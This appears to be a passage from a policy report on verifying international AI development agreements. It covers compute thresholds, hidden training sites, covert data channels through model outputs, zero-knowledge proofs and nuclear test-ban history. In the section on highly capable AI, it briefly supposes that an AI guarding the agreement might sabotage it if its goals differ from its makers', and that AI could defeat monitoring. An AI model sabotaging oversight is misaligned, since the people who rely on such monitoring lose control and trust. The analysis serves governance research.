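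Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the use of such trends. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. An acceleration limited to these fields would still be a concern, because programming is a large part of AI research. A doubling in speed is plausible enough that an agreement should prepare for it, but it has not been established for the whole industry.

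### If a short head start wins permanently

In the plain model, a deal can survive even if cheating goes undetected for years. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A's deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were a government's only reason to discount the future, δ would be about 0.94 per year, and with the payoffs above, the deal would survive a detection delay of ten years.

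Few people who worry about an AI race would accept a ten-year delay in catching a cheat. They fear that the cheat would keep what it had gained, so discovery would not return the parties to an even race. In the model, suppose there is a chance q that the cheat's head start has become permanent by the time inspectors discover the cheating, and that a permanent winner gets 5 in every later period. The cheat's expected payoff in each period after discovery is then 1 + 4q instead of 1.

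| Chance that the head start is permanent | Longest delay the deal survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 periods |
| 10% | 5 periods |
| 25% | 3 periods |
| 50% | None |

When cheating brings an even chance of winning permanently, as in the last case, it is the better choice at any δ below 1. Valuing the future more makes the punishment worse but also makes the victory more attractive. Without a permanent advantage, greater patience would help the deal last. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 would let it survive a detection delay of 13 periods instead of 6, because a patient party cares more about the long punishment.

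Nobody knows how long a head start a cheater would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secret project that kept up its normal pace for six months while the other side paused could therefore erase the American lead if the project were Chinese, or double it if it were American. The other side would need time to agree on a response and carry it out, so inspectors would have to catch the cheating well before the six months were up.

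### What better algorithms do to a compute limit

Many proposed agreements limit the compute that developers may use to train a model. Better algorithms and data weaken such a limit by reducing the compute needed to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

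The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and place no requirements on smaller ones. If the computation needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations when governments sign the treaty would take 10^22 two years later, the threshold below which the treaty has no requirements. With an approved run of 10^24 operations, developers could by then train a model that would have needed 10^26 at signing.

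| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after two years | Where a limit of 10^24 must move to keep the same models out |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 4× | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3.5× | 12× | 8 × 10^22 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 100× | 10^22 |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2,500× | 4 × 10^20 |

The 3.5× figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) and is close to several older estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate than any in the table, although its median across capability levels is about 16×. Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, few tests stay hard enough to compare models over many years, and most estimates miss gains from the later stages of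 training.

To address this problem, the treaty would let the parties change the thresholds and would restrict research into better algorithms. But each time a threshold is lowered, more ordinary work comes under inspection. A limit of 4 × 10^20 operations would cover laboratories that the original limit did not.

Some of the efficiency gain might fade under an agreement, because part of it comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the training compute. If nobody may build stronger teachers, developers will eventually run out of these gains, although they could still get many from existing models.

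Other improvements save much more compute at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in experiments with 10^15 operations, and 26 times less with 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a more extreme hypothetical algorithm that cuts compute by a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and 1,000 at 10^25. A small secret laboratory could test it at small scale and see little reason to continue. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A cap on large training runs would therefore also slow the discovery of algorithms that would undermine the cap.

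How much it would slow them is a crux. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models capability growth as proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves capability growth. But it assumes that AI researchers could not keep improving software without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but adds that the bottleneck could still appear later, especially if progress depends on algorithms that emerge only at new scales.

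### More computing after training

Limits on training also don't cover what a developer can do with a finished model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so the developer can often get better results by letting the model run longer, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. Neither adds to the compute used in training. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data. The size of a training run has therefore become a weaker guide to what a system can do.

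Verification would then have to cover every chip that can run a capable model, not only the clusters that can train one. Copies of a model working on separate problems have little need to communicate, so removing the fast cables between groups of chips would hardly slow them. In the MIRI paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart consider governance much harder once running existing models can be dangerous, because a laptop can already run small ones.

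Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this worse. A government can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, even if it can close data centers. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight, and each was trained with only about four or five times as much compute as the MIRI treaty would allow. A cheater could use hidden compute to improve such a model, which would usually take much less compute than training one from scratch. Violations therefore take less work the closer open models are to the frontier when an agreement is made.

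### Hidden chips and scattered training

A state could also split a forbidden project among many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, divided among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They think slow connections between the sites might raise the cost by, say, 30%, which a determined government could easily afford. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, although it used its own fast network.

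Each of the 20 sites would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, and data centers used most of their power for work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state could probably hide a site of this size if it had the chips. They would therefore track chips from the factory onward rather than search for suspicious buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch.

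Tracking chips from the factory works less well for those that have already left it. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite American export controls, so some of the world's stock has no reliable records. An inspected country could also falsely report declared chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

The speed of such a project matters as much as its secrecy. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. One hidden site with 5,000 chips would pass 10^24 operations, the MIRI treaty's absolute limit, in about six days. All 20 sites together would take 38 days to reach 10^26, even with the 30% penalty. Inspectors who discovered the sites after six months would be several months late. Destroying the chips then would not undo the violation, because the finished model would fit on a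 few disks.

A treaty with a low limit therefore can't depend on catching each violation before it is complete. It has to deter attempts, for example by making it likely that an engineer will report them, or leave so few chips unaccounted for that a hidden project could do little with them.

### Why the largest projects remain visible

Defenders of verification reply that hiding some AI work is much easier than hiding a project at the frontier. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI, a private research group, uses satellite images, building permits and other public documents to map large American data centers and list their owners, cost and power. Epoch AI does this without inspectors or spies. A government would have more sources, and a rival's frontier project would also need unusual amounts of electricity, cooling equipment and skilled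 labor.

Better algorithms don't automatically help a cheater catch up either. If everyone can use them, the side with more chips gets a better model out of the same discovery. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect, and suggest that watching the largest users may be enough when an agreement focuses on the highest capabilities at a given time. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* makes the same argument about Plan A, under which a covert project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

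The reply is strongest for agreements that let capabilities rise. Plan A's ceiling rises, so a hidden project has to outpace visible projects that have far more chips. Under a freeze, a hidden project only has to exceed a fixed level, which gets easier every year. The reply is also weaker when the danger doesn't depend on being ahead. A model that can help design a biological weapon remains dangerous even if others have better ones.

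A sudden discovery could upset this too. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would happen if Washington and Beijing both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm for building superintelligence. Each could run it in secret, so restraint would depend on both fearing the result. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* answers that breakthroughs which work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. That is a fair reading of the record, but AI now does a growing share of the research that humans used to do, so the record may be a less reliable guide to future breakthroughs.

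### Would highly capable AI defeat verification?

Scher and Thiergart compare verification with computer security, where planners define the most dangerous attacker as an operation of about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Very few organizations can mount such an operation today. If AI systems matched human experts, a state might use 100,000 of them in its most important operations, and operations as large as today's most dangerous ones might become common.

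Such systems could undermine verification by finding flaws in the chips used for monitoring, which take years to replace, or by breaking the cryptography that protects inspectors' records. Superintelligent systems might even invent new ways to make advanced chips, in which case watching today's factories would no longer show how many were being made.

AI could also help the inspectors, for instance by testing their equipment for weaknesses or drawing out the full abilities of a model they are examining. But Scher and Thiergart do not expect these benefits to cancel the threats. Hardware is slower to update than software, and an AI system that guards the agreement might sabotage it if its goals differ from those of its makers. They think that trying to design methods now that would withstand superintelligence is likely futile. They are still hopeful about verifying many nearer-term agreements,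 if governments have the will and allow intrusive access.

Their analysis raises a timing problem, because governments may agree to strict limits only after AI has become capable enough to frighten them, and by then the same capability may be undermining the tools for catching cheating. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, even a one-year program to build verification equipment might finish too late. Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google is a reason to expect more time, but planning on that extra time would be risky.

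### Plan A's ten years

The AI Futures Project gives a more optimistic estimate of how long monitoring could remain effective. *Introducing Plan A* supposes that China hides 1.5% of its compute and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

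Some accounts give the ten-year figure a different meaning. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a ten-year window before untrackable compute becomes feasible. Scott Alexander applies the decade only to the hidden 1.5%, and puts untrackable compute a few decades away. On his account, an agreement could pass the ten-year limit long before untrackable compute became feasible.

A rough calculation shows how much the decade depends on slower algorithmic progress. If a country hides 1.5% of its chips, algorithms must become about 67 times more efficient before those chips can do what its whole stock could do on the day of signing. That would take less than two years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and about six years if it doubled each year. It would take ten years only if efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

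This test is harsher than the AI Futures Project's. It measures when the hidden project would match an old level of capability, whereas the group estimates when that project would defeat rivals who are also advancing. Plan A would also deliberately slow algorithmic progress. The decade estimate is therefore defensible for a deal that works as designed, but not for a simple cap on compute while research continues at its present speed.

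### How fast verification has to improve

The same reasoning gives a general test. Let S be the work that all the world's AI chips can do in a month, u the share of it that inspectors can't account for, and T the detection delay in months. A cheat can do u × S × T of hidden work before anyone discovers it. If D is the compute needed to build the system that the agreement forbids, inspectors need to keep

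u × S × T < D.

Better algorithms reduce D every year, and new chips increase S. If D falls tenfold a year and the stock of chips stays the same, u × T must also fall tenfold a year. Inspectors who began with 1.5% of compute unaccounted for and a delay of twelve months would need about 0.5% and less than four months a year later, and about 0.15% and five weeks the year after that. If faster chips also doubled S each year, u × T would have to fall twentyfold a year.

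Verification must therefore improve faster than the problem grows. Inspectors can reduce u by finding more chips and T by checking more often, but each further reduction is likely to be harder than the last. They don't control D, which depends on research, on how much a model gains from extra computing after training, and on which open-weight models already exist, or S, which depends on how many chips the factories produce. If an agreement held efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year and stopped the stock from growing, u × T would have to fall by only a third each year, which seems much more achievable. Governments that want verification to last will probably have to slow algorithmic progress or chip production as well as pay for better inspections.

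## What inspections reveal, and whether technology can limit it

Inspectors who look more often, and at more of a data center, catch cheating sooner, but they also learn more about things unrelated to the agreement. A government that intends to comply may still keep them out, because its rival could use what they learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency–security trade-off is the main obstacle to limits on weapons.

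Coe and Vaynman ask why states engage in arms races when both sides would be better off negotiating the same result without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect anywhere it liked.

### How much openness an agreement can bear

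In their model, state B might arm and state A might inspect it. Let x be the access that B gives A's inspectors, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). An agreement has to meet two requirements.

- **Transparency.** Access must be high enough that B would expect to lose by cheating. Call the lowest such level x_min. It rises if B can arm quickly or if new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. It falls if A can see a lot with its own satellites and spies, and if they see enough, the parties need no inspections at all.
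- **Security.** Access must be low enough that A would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack B or outbuild it. Call the highest such level x_max.

A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if x_min is no greater than x_max.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose an agreement creates 100 points for the two sides to share. B could get 45 by expelling the inspectors and arming. A could get 40 + sx by turning on B, where s measures how much useful information leaks out as access increases. The agreement must offer each side at least what it could get by breaking it, so

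45 + 40 + sx ≤ 100, which means that x_max = 15/s.

If s is 30, B can safely allow access of up to 0.5, so inspectors who need 0.4 can do their job. If s is 60, the limit falls to 0.25 and no level of access satisfies both sides. They end up in a conflict that leaves them with a total of 85 points instead of 100.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections leaked nothing, the two sides, A and B, could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With complete access, A would see B cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so B would gain nothing by signing a deal before cheating.

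This result is less encouraging for AI because it requires much faster detection than current tools can reliably provide. The model also treats arming purely as a cost, so an agreement always produces savings the parties can share. But AI development also produces useful products and profits, so limiting it could cost both sides more than it saved. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that they leave out limits that sacrifice civilian benefits, such as a ban on all motor vehicles to make armies easier to monitor.

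The model also explains why a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that without a deal, B stays closed even though everyone knows it is arming. It does so to protect its chances in a conflict, not to hide the arming.

### Three arms races

The United States misread Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programs but also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was still hiding something, which contributed to the war in 2003.

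Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material were very low, a condition the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

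The third case is the Cold War. In 1951, a CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of sites linked to intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them in its own factories. Later in the decade, it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. The two sides then agreed on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The deal therefore resulted partly from better technology and partly from a change in what Soviet leaders believed.

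Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off sometimes blocked agreement in each of the three arms races, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They do not show that it caused all of that spending. They also knew how each negotiation ended when they judged how severe the trade-off had been, which could have biased their judgment. Documents written at the time, such as the 1951 report, reduce this concern.

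### What checking a training run could reveal

An AI data center contains many secrets close to what inspectors need to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. It identifies most of the leaks below. The last arises from recomputation, which requires the original data and model.

| What inspectors might ask for | What else it could reveal |
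|---|---|
| Lists of chips and how they are connected | How much computing a country could mobilize in a crisis, and how quickly |
| Records of use and outages | Bottlenecks, and how reliable the country's computing is |
| Reports on each training run | How often a laboratory experiments, and when its next model is due |
| Access to buildings | Which sites support military or intelligence work |
| Data, code and models to rerun | Training methods and the model's weights |

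A model's weights are probably the most valuable item for a rival, which could run the model without paying to train it. The inspection equipment is also a risk. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could build hidden functions for spying or sabotage into network taps and sensors.

Two properties of a technology help explain why these leaks matter more for some weapons than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call them distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses) and integration (how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology). Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and they learn more about other military and economic activities when the technology is widely used.

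Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but the technology has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections of it. Drones and cyber weapons are both hard to distinguish and widely used, which puts them in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where arms control failed for almost every technology. Vaynman and Volpe did the grading themselves, and they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

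Advanced AI chips look close to the dead zone, because the same cluster can train a forbidden model, run a chatbot or analyze spy photographs. Daley is a little more hopeful and puts large clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are at least big, visible industrial sites.

A technology can also move away from the dead zone. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because military rockets still resembled those that launched satellites. By the 1970s they kept long-range missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like civilian launch sites, and they reached agreements. Governments might similarly move military AI work out of commercial data centers. Inspectors at the commercial sites would then learn little about the military work, but the military sites would become the obvious place for forbidden training. The 2015 nuclear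 deal with Iran had a similar gap, since inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this arrangement, arguing that imperfect access may be enough and that Iran might have refused anything more.

### Three questions about a monitoring tool

The value of a new tool depends on more than how much it can detect. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) asks whether the tool works without the inspected side's consent, whether that side can control and confirm what the tool collects, and whether the tool makes concealment easier. Vaynman applied these questions to satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing, but they apply equally well to AI data centers.

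A rival can photograph a data center by satellite with or without an agreement, so using the same photographs to check compliance adds no risk. Visits also reveal less, because the building's location is no longer a secret. But satellite photographs don't show what the chips are computing.

Human inspectors are harder to control than devices. A host can decide which rooms an inspector enters, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to control, and a network tap that sends only fingerprints is easier still, because the host can check everything it sends. Vaynman adds that old, well-understood equipment has an advantage because the host knows what it can do.

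A tool that hides a company's trade secrets from inspectors makes an agreement easier to accept, but it may hide a forbidden model equally well. A fingerprint is therefore of little use unless inspectors can later demand proof of what it represents.

AI is a poor inspection tool by these standards, even though it can search satellite images and other intelligence much faster than people. The inspected state can't tell what its rival's software might infer from a given set of data, and the rival will not want to show how the software works. Vaynman concluded that AI would make agreements less likely, while small satellites would make them more likely.

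### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Fingerprints let inspectors hold evidence that they can't read, but either side might tamper with the device that makes them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that avoids this problem. One processor calculates the fingerprints and sends them along an optical fiber. A splitter, which only divides the light, gives the cluster's owner a copy of everything on the fiber, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The owner controls a second device, which forwards the fingerprints at regular intervals so that nobody can hide a message in their timing. Another splitter lets the inspectors check that this device has not changed the fingerprints.

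Some parts of ordinary network traffic must be random for security, and whoever chooses the random numbers could hide messages in them. To prevent this, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. If one picks 0110 and the other 1010, writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match gives 1100. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

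Nobody has yet built this gateway. The team's simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other network equipment already works at that speed, so money and engineering can probably close the gap.

The design protects the owner's secrets better than it prevents smuggling. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, the owner of 200,000 chips could hide 40 megabits per second in small variations in its models' answers, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That rate is 400,000 times the 100 bits per second that Cankaya guessed elsewhere, so neither figure deserves much weight until someone tests a real device. The worst case assumes that inspectors must tolerate small rounding differences. Recomputing the answers exactly would remove most of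 the opportunity to hide data.

### Watched rooms and information barriers

Checking the data behind a fingerprint requires handling it in readable form. Cankaya's isolated room, where several sets of machines recompute declared work, is one way to do this without showing inspectors the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a site may need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, and that guards the owner trusts should make sure staff do not carry out storage devices.

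The two sides could use a similar room to test a secret model for dangerous abilities. In its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, MIRI expects minimal versions of secure testing soon, but warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. MIRI also finds that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them, so even a perfectly secure room would not solve the problem of what to test for.

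A neutral organization could run the room and report only whether the owner had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would in principle remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to believe that the organization was impartial and free of spies, which is difficult after Iraq. Cankaya partly addresses this problem by using three separate sets of machines, so that no single party's equipment decides the result.

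Nuclear arms control faces much the same problem, because a measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead could also reveal its design. Researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, which process the measurement but keep sensitive details from the inspectors. Vaynman also describes a method for confirming that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Both methods are still research projects.

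*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that experts developed for the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile looked identical to the permitted SS-25 from outside, but the detector could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. According to the paper, AI has no equivalent that could detect a harmful outcome in advance. A fingerprint can help show which program ran, but no known physical signal distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one.

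### How far zero-knowledge proofs have come

A zero-knowledge proof might let an owner keep its data out of even a guarded room. The owner publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one model without revealing that model. It then proves that this exact model gave a certain answer to a certain request. The owner's software turns the calculation into a huge set of equations and responds to random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. It masks its responses to the tests with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

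These proofs now work for inference on large models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, could handle models with 13 billion parameters, or weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for a 32-billion-parameter model and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Proofs of training are less advanced. VeriLoRA proves one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a finished model. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

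| System | What it proves | Reported scale | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a model | 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | A whole reply | 32 billion parameters; 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | One token of a reply, by default | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them in use for each token; 111 tokens per second | Yes |
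| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds | Yes |

Sable is fast partly because it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would reveal a secret model's weights. At 300 proofs per check, inspectors would reach that number in fewer than 70 checks. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that kind of limit by masking the weights afresh in every proof. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) exposes more, because it requires the owner to reveal individual values from the model and its calculation.

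The computing needed for proofs is less of an obstacle than it used to be. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation. At that ratio, proving 0.3% of an owner's work to inspectors would take 12–15% as much computing as all of the work itself. Sable and FlashProve also replace the usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which is a bigger inconvenience because it changes the model slightly. In one test, Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, because the proof covers only that version.

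A training run repeats its calculations an enormous number of times and changes the weights at every step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every step from audits, which require less computation but prove only some property of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports timings for audits of models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. These timings are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data, so they are estimates, not tests of a complete proof.

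*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that cover a full training run. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The new design would add only about 2–10% to the developer's training costs, because the developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training and later prove only the pieces that inspectors picked at random. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, a random sample of 4,605 entries would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing every error. Each proof would also include a running total of the computation so far, so inspectors could confirm that a run had stayed below a limit while learning little about the model except its number of layers and rough size.

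This is a proposal, and nobody has measured the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest, in their view, is a proof of backpropagation, the calculation by which a model learns from its errors, for even a million parameters. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centers, both of which matter for frontier models. Like the other systems, it would prove nothing about undeclared work.

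### Whether better analysis shrinks the room for agreement

Daley thinks better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Software that finds signs of a forbidden training run can also find other things in the same data. Even a narrow compliance report, combined with satellite images, data on power use and job advertisements, might show when a laboratory will finish its next model.

1. The inspected government fears what its rival's software could infer, now or years later, so it hands over less data.
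2. Inspectors with less data are less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand a stricter standard.
4. The stricter standard requires more access, which makes the inspected government more afraid.

The earlier example shows how this could make an agreement impossible. Suppose better software lets inspectors manage with access of 0.3 instead of 0.4, but also doubles s, the rate at which useful information leaks, from 30 to 60. The most access that B can safely allow then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is less than the inspectors need even with the better software.

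Harack argues that new tools could have the opposite effect, making rules on AI credible without exposing secrets. In the example, a filter that cut s to 10 would make even complete access safe. Daley accepts part of this and asks for "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else in a way the inspected side can check. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but does not think it shows that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state.

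Which effect is larger probably depends on what the inspectors receive. Even excellent software can't infer much from a fingerprint and an occasional pass or fail, but it could infer a great deal from detailed logs, power readings and records of outages. Governments might have to rely on such detailed evidence if they made an agreement before the more private tools were ready, so Daley's loop is a greater danger for an early agreement than for a later one. Better analysis of satellite images matters less here, because a rival would do that even without an agreement.

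Filtering would not remove the third step. Daley notes that a zero-knowledge proof can limit what a rival learns, but a government must still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. But the loop is still only a prediction, and the opposite happened in the INF talks. The United States asked for less access once it had considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. Each side has a reason to moderate its demands when both must admit inspectors.

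### When spies already know the secrets

How much harm an inspection does also depends on what the rival already knows. If Chinese spies have copied a model's weights, or American spies have an accurate count of China's chips, inspectors who see the same things do little further harm. Widespread espionage and poor security at AI companies could therefore make inspections easier to accept, much as satellites made it less useful to hide a base's location.

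This argument is sound but incomplete, because a government rarely knows exactly what its rival has stolen. Inspections could also confirm stolen information and keep it up to date. Last year's theft does little to reduce the harm from revealing next year's model. A company that discovers a leak is also more likely to improve its security than to invite inspectors in, and it would then have more to lose from openness again.

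Inspections are unlikely to reveal the same amount about both sides. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their more open society already put them at a disadvantage, so they favored inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. Epoch AI can already map many American data centers from public documents, so inspecting them would reveal less new information. A more secretive government would disclose more in the same inspection, and might want something else in return.

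## What better monitoring did for nuclear and biological arms control

Better monitoring did not quickly lead to a full ban on nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958, and within about ten years seismologists could detect underground explosions as well as American negotiators had wanted. Yet countries did not adopt the text of a full ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

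### The experts' conference of 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests had created public pressure for a ban. Instruments could detect explosions in the air or the ocean fairly easily, but deep underground explosions could be detected only by their seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Scientists had recordings of just one such test, an American explosion called Rainier in 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

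In July 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to design a monitoring network. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the American and Soviet governments disagreed about the meeting's purpose. The Americans wanted to find out whether a nuclear test ban was possible, while the Soviets thought a ban was coming and that the scientists were there to settle the details.

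The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations, but the Soviet delegation would not accept that many. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed about 170 stations, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides recommended a system based on his plan.

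The scientists expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to look just like five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to visit these sites, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that each team would need to search 40 to 80 square miles. The conference did not settle who could order a visit. The Western governments wanted a visit after every unexplained event, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

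### How the same data gave two answers

In January 1959, American negotiators presented data from new underground tests and said the proposed network would reach 90% only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton tests. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

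Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes the technical meeting that followed in late 1959. Both delegations tried to work out how large a seismic signal an explosion makes. Where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, they proposed

- M = 3.65 + log Y (American)
- M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y (Soviet)

For a one-kiloton test, log Y is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large, so the signal the Soviets predicted was about 3.5 times as large as the one the Americans predicted. A larger signal can be confused with fewer earthquakes. The Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year above the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, and the Soviets counted 3,000. A formula that seismologists derived for the Nevada test site in 1981 gives 3.92, almost exactly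 halfway between the two magnitudes, although the magnitude scales may not match perfectly.

Barth found that the scientists divided along national lines on nearly everything. No Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph, for example, and no American criticized it. But Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a ban, presented a theory that badly damaged the case for one. According to the theory, setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 300. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima could then go undetected by the network.

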